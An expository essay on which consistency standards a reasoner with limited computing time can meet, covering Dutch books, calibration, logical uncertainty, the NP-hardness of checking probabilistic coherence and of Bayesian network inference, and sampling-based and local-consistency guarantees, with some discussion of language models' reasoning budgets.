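# Which consistency requirements a reasoner with limited computing time can meet

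## Coherence, honesty and the limit on thinking time

Bounded rationality is the study of how people and machines reason, and ought to reason, when time, memory and information are limited. The usual point of comparison is Bayesianism, the theory that a rational person holds beliefs in degrees, written as numbers from 0 to 1, that obey the laws of probability. This standard is hard to apply because nobody can check all their beliefs against one another, and a person or program that must answer within a minute can check very few. The problem now matters in practice because companies sell language models (programs trained on large bodies of text that answer questions in text) whose thinking time the user can turn up or down. Anyone evaluating such a model has to decide which standards still apply when it has little time to think.

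### Coherence and the Dutch book

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution agrees with all of them. A distribution divides a total weight of 1 among the possible worlds, each of which assigns true or false to every basic claim under discussion. The probability of a claim is the combined weight of the worlds in which it is true. With a single basic claim A, there are two worlds, one where A is true and one where it is false. Their weights add up to 1, so coherent probabilities for A and not-A must also add up to 1.

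Suppose someone states a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A. By those probabilities, 0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if A is true, and 0.50 is a fair price for one that pays 1 if A is false. A bettor sells them both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.10. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets at someone's stated probabilities that loses them money whatever happens. If the stated probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would instead buy both tickets for 0.90 and collect 1.

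The word "coherent" in this sense comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose 1937 essay appeared in English as *Foresight* (1992). By de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities stated for any finite collection of claims are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. If a distribution agrees with all the stated probabilities, then under that distribution every ticket has an expected gain of zero at its stated price. Any bundle of tickets then also has an expected gain of zero, so it cannot lose in every world. For the converse, each possible world can be written as a list of 1s and 0s, with one entry per claim. The coherent lists of probabilities are the weighted averages of these lists, and they fill a shape with flat sides. If a stated list lies outside the shape, a flat surface separates the two, and the tilt of that surface gives the stakes of a winning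 set of bets. For A and not-A, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shape is the line segment between them. The stated probabilities (0.6, 0.5) lie off this segment, so they are incoherent.

An incoherent person need not lose money. They can decline to bet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, and they would make a sure gain if the bettor took the wrong side of each ticket. The bets show that the person's numbers conflict, and they can also measure the conflict. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) scores the answers of language models by arbitrage profit, the largest sure gain per unit staked. In the example above, the two tickets have a combined stake of 2 and the sure gain is 0.10, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05. This is also the distance to the nearest coherent answers. Shifting each number by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45,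 removes the Dutch book. The two quantities are equal in general, if distance means the largest change to any one number.

An auditor can compute this score on the day of the forecast, before the outcome is known. But the score depends on which questions the auditor asks. Adding a question can raise the score but never lower it, so even if ten related claims show no inconsistency, an eleventh could still reveal one.

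### Being coherent and being right

A reasoner's probabilities can be coherent, meaning consistent with one another, and still have nothing to do with the facts. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a dogmatic forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. The forecaster imagines one future and assigns probability 1 to everything that happens in it and 0 to everything else. These probabilities are coherent because they all match a single distribution, the one that puts all its weight on that future. Many people could win money by betting against the forecaster, but they would have to know something about stocks, because no combination of bets at these probabilities guarantees a profit.

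Accuracy is how close stated probabilities are to what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A dogmatist who gives probability 1 to a falsehood gets the worst possible score on that claim, which is 1.

Calibration is a separate requirement. A reasoner is calibrated if the claims it gives probability p turn out true about a fraction p of the time. If the things someone calls 30 percent likely happen 80 percent of the time, their probabilities are a poor guide to what will happen. A reasoner can be calibrated and still know very little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is calibrated.

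A calibrated reasoner can be incoherent. Suppose a reasoner assigns probabilities to 200 claims and their negations. For 100 claims, it gives both the claim and its negation 0.6. For the other 100, it gives the claim 0.6 and the negation 0.2, and 80 of these claims are true. The reasoner has assigned 0.6 to 300 statements, of which 180 are true (100 from the first group and 80 from the second), and 0.2 to 100 statements, of which 20 are true. It is therefore perfectly calibrated, but a bettor can make a Dutch book on every pair because the two probabilities add up to 1.2 or 0.8 instead of 1.

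### A far digit of pi

So far, the logical relations between claims have been easy to see. A short deadline becomes a problem when they are hard to see. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways of being unsure what a computer will print. In empirical uncertainty, the reasoner doesn't know the input, perhaps because it depends on an unseen coin toss, which only observation can settle. In logical uncertainty, the reasoner knows the program and its input but hasn't worked out the result, which enough thought alone could settle.

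Their example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who does not remember the digit and has one second to reply should sensibly give the claim a probability of 0.1, since there are ten digits and no time to tell them apart. But a perfectly coherent reasoner has to answer 0 or 1. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the definition of pi and the rules of arithmetic, and a claim cannot be less probable than something it follows from. The reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the reasoner equally sure of that. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to work by the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

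Logical omniscience is the idealising assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring trace it to two requirements of standard Bayesian theory. A rational person must be at least as confident in a claim's consequences as in the claim itself, and must be certain of every tautology, however long or complex.

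The person who says 0.1 has not reasoned badly. If we treat the ten digits as equally likely, the reply 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.09 (a tenth of 0.81, plus nine tenths of 0.01), compared with 0.10 for the reply 0 and 0.90 for the reply 1. One of the two extreme replies is the coherent one, but a person with one second cannot know which, and either does worse on average than 0.1. A bettor can make a Dutch book against 0.1 by buying the ticket at 0.10 and collecting 1 if the digit is a 7, and by selling the ticket and keeping the 0.10 if it is not. But the bettor must first compute the digit to know which side to take, and so needs more time than the person had.

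Now ask the same person about all ten candidates for that digit, and suppose the reply is 0.1 each time. These ten numbers add up to 1, as they should, because the digit has exactly one value. Replies of 0 to all ten would add up to 0, and a bettor could exploit them with no knowledge of pi. So one second is enough to respect the fact that exactly one candidate is right, and too little to respect the fact about which one it is. What changes between these two standards is the list of possible worlds. Rule out only the worlds where the digit has no value or several, and ten remain, over which 0.1 apiece is coherent. Rule out every world that conflicts with arithmetic and one remains. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for something like the looser standard under the name of approximate coherence: someone who realises that two claims exclude each other should give them probabilities that sum to at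 most 1, even before being able to settle either. (Their own proposal, logical induction, concerns a reasoner who keeps refining its probabilities without end.)

Skipper and Bjerring show that a standing condition on beliefs cannot require easy logic without also requiring hard logic. Suppose a reasoner must accept whatever follows by one trivial step from what it already accepts. It must then accept whatever follows trivially from each new belief, and so on. Since every long proof is a chain of trivial steps, this rule requires all of logic. But without any such rule, nothing distinguishes a competent reasoner from someone who denies the obvious. Skipper and Bjerring instead describe a reasoner by the number n of inference steps it can perform, and ask what lies within n steps of its starting point. If B is n steps from A, and C is n steps from B, then C may be 2n steps from A, which would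 put it out of reach for a reasoner that starts at A.

### What a budget is

A compute budget, or thinking budget, is a cap on computation before an answer is due. For an algorithm, the cap is naturally measured in elementary steps. Theorists usually let it grow with the length of the question, since longer questions take longer even to read. Many follow the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, which counts a task as feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) describes feasible reasoning as keeping the search for a proof, or the verification of one, within definite limits. The Cobham-Edmonds standard limits only how fast the number of steps grows, so an algorithm can meet it and still need more steps than anyone will ever have time to run.

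A budget can also limit how much a reasoner observes. In *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026), an agent reads a string of symbols, the time spent is the number of symbols read, and the agent is justified in believing only what those symbols establish. More time suffices for everything that less time suffices for, and the same is true of Skipper and Bjerring's inference steps. This concerns what a reasoner could reach with the extra time, and whether a particular person or model uses that time well is an empirical question.

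For language models, thinking time is usually measured in reasoning tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A hard cap on tokens is the closest match to the theorist's budget, but the match is rough. A large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one, and a model that writes no reasoning still computes something before it replies. Many developers also offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. This is looser than a cap because it changes how long the model tends to reason, and the actual length still varies from question to question. A user can also increase the computation by asking the same question several times and combining the replies. The budget is then the total over all the attempts.

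The experiment by Andrews and Sarkar shows how much such details affect what a result means. They ran each model at its provider's default reasoning setting, limited each reply to 8,192 tokens, and put their main model through five passes. Usually they scored each pass separately and averaged the scores, so the extra passes only made the measurement steadier. In one variant they averaged the replies before scoring them, which made the extra passes part of the reasoner's budget. In the baseline version they also put each question in a separate session. A model that is asked about A in one session and not-A in another cannot compare its two replies, however many tokens it uses on each. If the replies are consistent, it is because the model arrives at them in a stable way.

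### Answers, procedures and reports

A standard for reasoners may apply to the answers they state, to the procedure that produced the answers, or to their report of that procedure. Coherence, accuracy and calibration are standards for answers, and an auditor can test them without knowing how the reasoner works. A rule such as "check that the ten probabilities sum to 1 before replying" governs the procedure, and to enforce it an auditor has to inspect the procedure itself, or at least a record of it. An auditor can read a report without inspecting the procedure, but has to compare the two to test the report.

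Two people could both answer 0.1 to the question about pi by simply dividing 1 by 10. One says so, and the other claims to have run a long calculation that came out inconclusive. Their answers are equally coherent and accurate, but only the first person is honest about how they reached theirs.

A reasoner is honest when it states what it believes, both about the question and about how it arrived at the answer. An honest reasoner may still be wrong or incoherent. Someone whose degrees of belief are 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A reports them honestly by saying 0.6 and 0.5. Coherence is a relation among many claims and can depend on logical facts that nobody has yet worked out, whereas honesty depends on whether a statement matches the speaker's own state. A person can truthfully say "I did not compute the digit" without knowing the digit and in hardly any time.

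Coherence and honesty can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone forced to post betting odds on a claim that they know to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any number strictly between 0 and 1 guarantees a loss to an opponent who knows the answer and takes the right side, while posting 0 or 1 might avoid the loss. But the person's evidence may support an intermediate degree of confidence, and then posting 0 or 1 misstates their belief. An overseer who penalized every incoherence in a reasoner's answers, without allowing enough computing time to remove it, would reward this kind of misstatement.

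A reasoner's report about its own procedure can be false without any intent to mislead, because the reasoner has poor access to its own workings. Garrabrant and colleagues list knowledge of one's own beliefs as a separate goal for a good reasoner. For language models, it is also unclear what should count as a belief. Andrews and Sarkar can leave open whether a model's replies correspond to "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense, because coherence is a property of the replies alone. A test of honesty needs some independent sign of what the model believes or did, such as its behaviour on related tasks or a record of its computation.

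### The question for a given budget

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) separates two easily confused questions: how a decision maker with scarce resources should best depart from the ideal, and whether any efficient algorithm can achieve the ideal. A fair standard depends on the answer to the second, because it makes little sense to blame a reasoner for lacking a property that no procedure could achieve in the time allowed.

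Requiring only that some procedure has the property is too weak a test, because a dogmatist can pass it. The dogmatist fixes one possible world in advance and answers every question by looking it up there. If the basic claims are logically independent of one another, this takes about as many steps as the question is long, and the answers are perfectly coherent but worthless. So the reasoner must also be competent, meaning that its answers use the evidence it has and what it can work out before the deadline. "Competent" has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition matters a great deal. A requirement is fair at a budget of B steps or reasoning tokens if a reasoner can meet it within B on every question of the relevant kind while remaining competent. The requirement may concern the answers, the procedure or the report. The question is which properties one can require of every competent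 reasoner with budget B.

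## Proofs that some requirements cannot be met quickly

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. An algorithm meets the Cobham-Edmonds standard if it runs in polynomial time. The theory first bears on coherence in the problem of deciding whether any probability distribution agrees with all the stated probabilities in a list of claims.

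### Checking a list of probabilities

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed this problem in 1986. In *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (1988), Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou worked out how hard it is, beginning with one of Nilsson's examples. If A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, then "if A then B" cannot have probability 0.6. The conditional is false when A is true and B is false, which has probability at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the conditional has probability at most 0.5.

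A set of n basic claims gives 2ⁿ possible worlds, so two claims give four worlds and 50 give more than a quadrillion. To look for a distribution, an auditor has to solve a set of linear equations with one unknown weight for each world. Each stated probability gives one equation, another makes the weights add up to 1, and no weight may be negative. The equations are simple, but with 50 claims there are far too many unknowns to write down.

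Some problems are hard to solve even though a proposed solution is easy to check. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But if someone supplies the 300 names, a checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs. The names are a certificate, which is short evidence that lets a checker confirm an answer faster than anyone could find it. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that can be confirmed in polynomial time. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

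The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether a given formula is true in at least one possible world. The formula is usually a list of clauses that must all hold, where each clause joins basic claims or their negations with "or".

Satisfiability becomes a question about coherence if we give every clause of a formula probability 1. If a distribution over worlds matches these probabilities, every world with positive probability makes every clause true, so the formula is satisfiable. Conversely, if some world makes every clause true, the distribution that puts all its weight on that world matches the probabilities. The probabilities are therefore coherent exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast test for coherence would also be a fast test for satisfiability, so checking coherence is NP-hard.

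A small example is the four clauses "A or B", "A or not-B", "not-A or B" and "not-A or not-B". Each of the four worlds makes exactly one clause false, so the clauses' probabilities add up to 3 under any distribution. A reasoner can therefore coherently assign 0.75 to each clause, but not 1. The conflict is easy to spot here, but it may be hard to spot with a thousand clauses over 300 basic claims.

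The probabilities add difficulty beyond that of the logic. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete when each clause has at most two parts, although ordinary satisfiability is then easy. Their proof uses the NP-complete puzzle of colouring countries red, green or blue so that no two neighbours match. They assign each country a probability of 1/3 for each colour. They then assign probability 1 to each claim that a country does not have two particular colours at once, and to each claim that two neighbours are not both a particular colour.

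Suppose a distribution meets all these conditions. The three colours of a country exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1, so each country has exactly one colour in every world with nonzero weight. Neighbours also differ in each of these worlds, so each one solves the puzzle. Conversely, rotating the colours of any solution twice gives two more solutions, and putting a weight of 1/3 on each of the three reproduces every stated probability. The probabilities make the problem hard, because without the thirds, a world in which no country has any colour would satisfy the remaining conditions. *Extending Description Logic EL++ with Linear Constraints on the Probability of Axioms* (2019) reports the same effect in EL++, a logic in which ordinary reasoning takes polynomial time but adding probabilities makes satisfiability NP-complete.

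*A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) identifies a restricted setting where an auditor can replace the search with a list of simple linear rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of A and not-A must sum to 1. It also proves that, unless P equals NP, no list of linear rules that an auditor could write out in polynomial time guarantees coherence once the claims can combine two basic claims.

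### Certificates for coherence and incoherence

If a list of k probabilities is coherent, there is a short proof that it is, because Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that some distribution agreeing with the list gives weight to at most k+1 worlds, even if others spread their weight over all 2ⁿ.

The weights have to satisfy only k+1 equations, one for each stated probability and one requiring the weights to sum to 1. If a distribution uses more than k+1 worlds, it has more weights than equations, so we can raise some weights and lower others while still satisfying every equation. We can continue this adjustment until one of the weights reaches zero, drop that world, and repeat until at most k+1 worlds remain. The weights can also be fractions of manageable length.

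For 100 stated probabilities about 1,000 basic claims, the certificate is a list of at most 101 worlds and their weights. A checker evaluates each of the 100 claims in each world, which takes at most 10,100 evaluations, then adds up the weights to check the stated probabilities. The problem is therefore in NP, and because it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete. *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017) proves a similar bound for a richer language whose formulas can include probabilities. Finding the worlds may still take a very long time, unless the reasoner who stated the probabilities can supply them.

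The natural certificate for incoherence, by contrast, can be hard to check. It is a Dutch book, which is short to write down because it needs only one stake per claim, but the checker must confirm that it wins in every world. If we treat the stakes as positive or negative weights on the claims, the bettor's worst case is the world where the true claims have the smallest total weight. Finding that world is equivalent to MAXSAT, the problem of finding a world where the true clauses have the largest total weight. MAXSAT is NP-complete even when each clause has only two parts, so an auditor could have a valid Dutch book and no fast way to confirm that it is one.

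There is strong reason to doubt that any other kind of certificate would be short for every incoherent list. Giving probability 1 to every clause of an unsatisfiable formula produces an incoherent list, so if every incoherent list had a short certificate, every unsatisfiable formula would have one too. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has a short certificate. Most complexity theorists think the two classes differ. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, NP would also equal coNP.

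Particular cases of incoherence can still be easy to prove. If a reasoner assigns 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A, a checker need consider only two worlds. Checking is much harder for bets on quantities that vary continuously, where confirming a sure loss means showing that a function is negative everywhere. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)*, note that such problems are generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves them all, or NP-hard where they are decidable. They propose a weaker form of coherence that can be checked in polynomial time.

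### A cheap way to be coherent

These results concern someone who has to judge a list of numbers they are given. A reasoner instead chooses its own numbers, and it can make them coherent with very little computation by answering every question as if one possible world were the actual one, as the dogmatist does.

A reasoner can also be less extreme than the dogmatist by keeping a fixed list of 1,000 worlds and giving each claim the fraction of them in which it is true. This takes about 1,000 times as long as consulting one world, and the answers are still coherent. They can also be sensible if the reasoner has chosen the worlds well.

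But this works only if the basic claims can take any combination of values. If the reasoner must also respect background facts, it needs a world in which all those facts hold. When the facts are the clauses of a formula, finding such a world means solving the satisfiability problem.

### What makes coherence costly

A reasoner with 1,000 worlds gives probability 0 to any claim that is false in all of them, even if the claim could easily be true. It seems reasonable to forbid this by requiring a positive probability for every claim that is true in at least one possible world. Coherence already requires probability 0 for contradictions, so a reasoner that met both requirements would give a formula positive probability exactly when the formula is satisfiable. If it could do this for every formula in polynomial time, it would decide satisfiability in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. *Causal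 Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018) uses the same step in a logic for simulation programs, where the statement that a formula has positive probability is satisfiable exactly when the formula is.

The requirement is only that a reasoner not rule out anything logically possible, yet it makes coherence infeasible. But the proof relies on the difference between 0 and a very small number, so it does not apply to a reasoner that is allowed an error of, say, 0.01.

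A similar difficulty arises when a reasoner already has a coherent distribution and needs to compute answers from it. A Bayesian network compactly describes a distribution over many variables. For each variable, it lists the variables that directly influence it, called its parents, and gives a table of the variable's probabilities for each combination of the parents' values. The probability of a possible world is the product of the matching table entries. Any such network describes a coherent distribution, but a reasoner could hold its beliefs in this form and still be unable to compute the probabilities it needs before a deadline.

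*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains a 1990 proof by Gregory Cooper that computing exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. The proof encodes a formula in a network. One can make every basic claim a fair coin toss, add a variable for each clause whose value depends on the tosses, and combine these variables step by step into a final one that is true exactly when every clause is. The probability of the final variable is then the fraction of the 2ⁿ worlds in which the formula is true. Computing this fraction means counting the formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether it has any. Counting problems of this kind form the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), and *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) describes inference in these networks as hard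 for #P. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) points out that even deciding whether a probability is above zero is NP-hard.

A reasoner can easily get a rough estimate of the final variable's probability by tossing the coins many times and recording how often the formula comes out true. Rough estimates are much harder to get when the reasoner must condition on evidence, which means discarding the worlds that conflict with the evidence and rescaling the weights of the rest. A dogmatist whose one world conflicts with the evidence has no worlds left, and a reasoner that tosses coins may have to wait an enormously long time for a result that fits the evidence.

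Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that no method avoids this problem in general, unless P equals NP, because approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard whether the error is measured as a difference or as a ratio, as Huggins reports. To see why, suppose a procedure always estimates conditional probabilities to within 0.49. Given a satisfiable formula, we condition on its being true and ask for the probability of the first basic claim. If the answer is above 0.5, the true probability is above 0, so the formula has a solution in which the claim is true. If the answer is 0.5 or less, the true probability is below 1, so the formula has a solution in which the claim is false. We fix the first claim accordingly, add it to the evidence, and ask about the next. After n questions, the values of all the basic claims form a solution. If the formula was unsatisfiable, a final check of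 the clauses will show that the procedure has failed.

A reasoner that answers 0.5 to every question is never off by more than 0.5, but guaranteeing an error of at most 0.49 is already NP-hard. Dagum and Luby showed that a fast randomized algorithm could meet this standard with high probability only if every problem in NP had a fast randomized solution, which complexity theorists think unlikely. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, add that a single piece of evidence is enough to make approximation hard if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0.

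### Coherence over arithmetic

If there are finitely many basic claims, a reasoner with unlimited time can be coherent by going through every possible world, but in arithmetic even unlimited time is not enough. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) considers probabilities for all the sentences of a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a theory can express claims about what any computer program will do. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and if, whenever the theory proves that two sentences exclude each other, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. No computable assignment is coherent, which means that any program that returns a probability for every sentence after a finite time must violate one of these conditions somewhere.

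A set of sentences is complete if, for every sentence, it contains that sentence or its negation, and consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by J. Barkley Rosser, shows that no program can decide membership in a complete and consistent set that includes the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

Suppose a program could compute a coherent assignment. We could then use it to build such a set. We list all the sentences and go through them in order, accepting each sentence or its negation so that everything accepted so far has a positive probability of being true together. We can always do this, because if C is the combination of everything accepted so far and S is the next sentence, the probabilities of "C and S" and "C and not-S" add up to the probability of C, which is positive, so at least one of them is positive. The accepted sentences never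 contradict one another or the axioms, because coherence gives every contradiction probability 0. The set is also complete, since we accept either the sentence or its negation at every step, and a program can decide what is in it. This contradicts the theorem, so no program can compute a coherent assignment.

This also means that no program can achieve coherence by choosing one complete and consistent extension of the theory and being certain of every sentence in it, since no program can compute which sentences such an extension contains. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 1964 result by the logician Haim Gaifman that every coherent assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of these extensions, which act as possible worlds. A program can produce a series of estimates for each sentence that approach coherent values in the limit, but that alone does not constrain its estimates at any particular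 deadline.

Unlike the results about NP, this theorem depends on no unproved assumption. But it concerns a single program that must assign probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic. Any finite list of sentences has coherent probabilities, and a program could store them in a table, although no general method will find the right table for every list.

### Knowledge and the length of proofs

Similar limits apply to a reasoner that counts some claims as known instead of assigning probabilities. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, usually assumes logical omniscience. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, propose a test for when this idealization goes too far. A system passes the weak version if, whenever it can establish that the agent knows F, F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the statement "the agent knows F". The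 strong version also requires an algorithm that constructs the proof from that statement in polynomial time.

They measure the statement of knowledge because stating a fact is different from being able to establish it. Writing down Fermat's Last Theorem did not help anyone prove it. By contrast, the Coq proof of the Four Colour Theorem contains enough information for another computer to verify the theorem.

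Under the usual assumptions, standard epistemic logics fail both tests. In these logics, the statement that the agent knows F is only one symbol longer than F. If one of them passed the weak test, every theorem would have a short proof, including every tautology of propositional logic. Since a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, NP would then equal coNP. If one passed the strong test, P would equal NP. Artemov and Kuznets also consider an agent that starts out knowing only the axioms and has to derive everything else. The logics still fail, because this agent can also come to know every theorem, and its derivations are, if anything, longer.

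Including the number of reasoning steps in the statement does help. Artemov and Kuznets replace "the agent knows F" with "the agent can know F in n steps" and count n towards the statement's length. The resulting logic passes the weak test if a proof's length is the number of formulas in it. If the statement also records how the steps fit together and which axioms they use, an algorithm can reconstruct the proof quickly and the logic passes the strong test. The result is a form of justification logic, in which a statement of knowledge includes the reasons for it.

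Changing the logic in this way removes the implication that someone who knows the rules of chess also knows a strategy that never loses, though it does not make any agent faster. Standard epistemic logic treats chess and tic-tac-toe alike, because such a strategy follows from the rules in both games. An average adult can remember why a tic-tac-toe strategy is safe, but nobody has a feasible proof for chess. If we apply this idea to a reasoner with a deadline, we should require it to know only what it can derive before the deadline, much as Skipper and Bjerring describe reasoners by the number of inference steps they can perform. However, Artemov and Kuznets analyze only outright knowledge and leave knowledge that depends on further assumptions to future work.

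### How far the proofs reach

Apart from the theorem about arithmetic, the conclusions that no fast method exists depend on unproved assumptions, usually that P differs from NP. Whether P differs from NP was still an open question in early December 2026. In the Computational Complexity post of 3 December, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. OpenAI had released solutions to hundreds of open problems in October, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, judged that none of them made progress on P versus NP. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem but mentions no solution to P versus NP.

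Exact inference in a Bayesian network requires counting, and recent proofs have come closer to showing how hard counting is. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof from Anthropic about the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is found by choosing one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying the chosen entries, and adding up the products over all possible choices. Computing it is as hard as any counting problem in #P. Anthropic's proof establishes that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a second proof on the same day, and that researchers had seen the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. But an ordinary computer can do more than add and multiply, such as inspect individual digits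 and choose its next step accordingly. Nobody yet knows whether it could solve the counting problems in #P in polynomial time.

Even if P differs from NP, an NP-hard problem may be easy in most of the cases that people meet, because hardness means only that no fast algorithm gets every case right. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a polynomial-time test of coherence for clauses with at most two parts, provided that the links between basic claims form no loops. For Bayesian networks, Huggins describes a fast randomized method by Dagum and Luby for approximating conditional probabilities, which works if changing the values of a variable's parents never changes its probabilities by too large a factor. The hard networks contain variables that others fix almost completely, as the tosses fix the clause variables in Cooper's encoding. The proofs don't show whether the questions put to a particular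 reasoner resemble the hard cases or the easy ones.

The proofs concern how the work grows as sets of questions get larger, so they also don't give a number of steps for any single set. A computer can check ten claims built from ten basic claims for coherence in well under a second, because they involve only 1,024 possible worlds. If a reasoner gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5, NP-hardness does not explain the error.

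## Guarantees that hold at a fixed budget

The hardness proofs rule out fast methods that are right in every case. They leave open what a reasoner can do if it is allowed to be slightly wrong, or if it only has to satisfy a critic who also has limited computing time.

### Answering every question from one sample

A reasoner that keeps a fixed list of worlds, and takes the probability of a statement to be the fraction of those worlds where it is true, is always coherent, but its accuracy depends on the list. Suppose it has a program that draws worlds at random from a distribution it trusts, such as a Bayesian network with no evidence to condition on. It draws N worlds once and uses the same N for every question.

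Its answers are then likely to be close to the probabilities under the trusted distribution. Hoeffding's inequality (1963) implies that the chance of a sampled fraction missing the true probability by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For an error of 0.05 and 99 percent confidence, N = 1,060 worlds is enough. If the reasoner wants 99 percent confidence that a thousand answers are all within 0.05, it has to divide the allowed 1 percent chance of error among them, but this raises N only to 2,442. For a million answers, N is 3,823. The bound does not depend on the number of basic claims, so the same sample size works for ten or ten thousand.

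The reasoner must use the same worlds for every question. Suppose A has probability 0.5, and the reasoner draws 1,060 worlds to answer A and a fresh 1,060 to answer not-A. Each answer is probably accurate to within 0.05, but the two typically add up to something like 0.98 or 1.02, and a bettor can make a Dutch book. With a shared sample they add up to exactly 1, because each world counts towards one claim or the other. (Asking a language model all its questions at once gives it a similar chance to make its answers fit together.)

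Hoeffding's bound assumes that the questions do not depend on the sample. Someone who has seen the sampled worlds can ask whether the actual world is one of them, and the reasoner will answer 1, although the true probability may be close to 0. A larger sample protects against this for short claims. With about 140,000 worlds, the reasoner can be 99 percent confident that its answers to all claims of up to 1,000 bits are within 0.05 of the true probabilities. A claim that lists 140,000 worlds is much longer than that, so the guarantee does not cover it.

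The method fails when the reasoner has to condition on unlikely evidence. If the evidence has a prior probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the reasoner needs about 1.1 trillion draws on average to find one match. At a billion draws a second, that takes 18 minutes, and collecting 1,060 matches takes about two weeks. A reasoner with 2,442 worlds will almost certainly have no match at all, so it has to divide zero by zero. Its estimate of 0 for the probability of the evidence is well within the permitted error of 0.05, but that error is enormous compared with 2⁻⁴⁰. If the evidence is the result of 40 particular coin tosses, the reasoner can fix those coins and toss the others. It has no such shortcut in general when the evidence is the outcome of a long calculation involving many tosses, and conditioning is NP-hard because of such cases.

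### Local checks on approximate counts

In *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a short list of rules that an auditor can use to check a reasoner's estimates without knowing how it produced them. They want to find the weakest axioms that still allow the standard facts about probability to be proved using only polynomial-time concepts. In this setting, a possible world is a string of n fair coin tosses, and a claim is a Boolean circuit C, a fixed arrangement of logical operations that turns the string into a 1 (true) or a 0 (false). The reasoner reports P_δ(C), an estimate that is supposed to be within δ of the true probability of C.

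Three of the axioms are undemanding. Estimates must lie between 0 and 1, they must be exact for a circuit that ignores its input, and two estimates of the same circuit at precisions δ₁ and δ₂ may differ by at most δ₁ + δ₂ + β, where β is an allowance for rounding that one can make as small as one likes. The axiom that does the work is local consistency. Let C₀ and C₁ be the circuits that result from fixing the last coin toss in C to 0 and to 1. Then

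|P_δ(C) − ½(P_δ(C₀) + P_δ(C₁))| ≤ 2δ + β.

The true probabilities satisfy this equation exactly, since the last toss is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The estimate for C can be off by up to δ, and so can the average of the other two, so the two sides can differ by up to 2δ. If δ is 0.01 and the reasoner reports 0.46 and 0.58 for the two halves, their average is 0.52. It may report 0.50 for C, but if it reports 0.55, at least one of the three estimates is off by more than δ.

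Chen and colleagues prove that any function that satisfies these axioms for all circuits is a correct approximate counter. Suppose some estimate were too far from the truth. Asking for a much finer precision would leave most of the error in place. Local consistency, which compares only three numbers at a time, then implies that fixing the last toss one way or the other gives a circuit with nearly as large an error. After n such steps, every toss is fixed and some error remains. This contradicts the requirement that the estimate be exact for a circuit that ignores its input.

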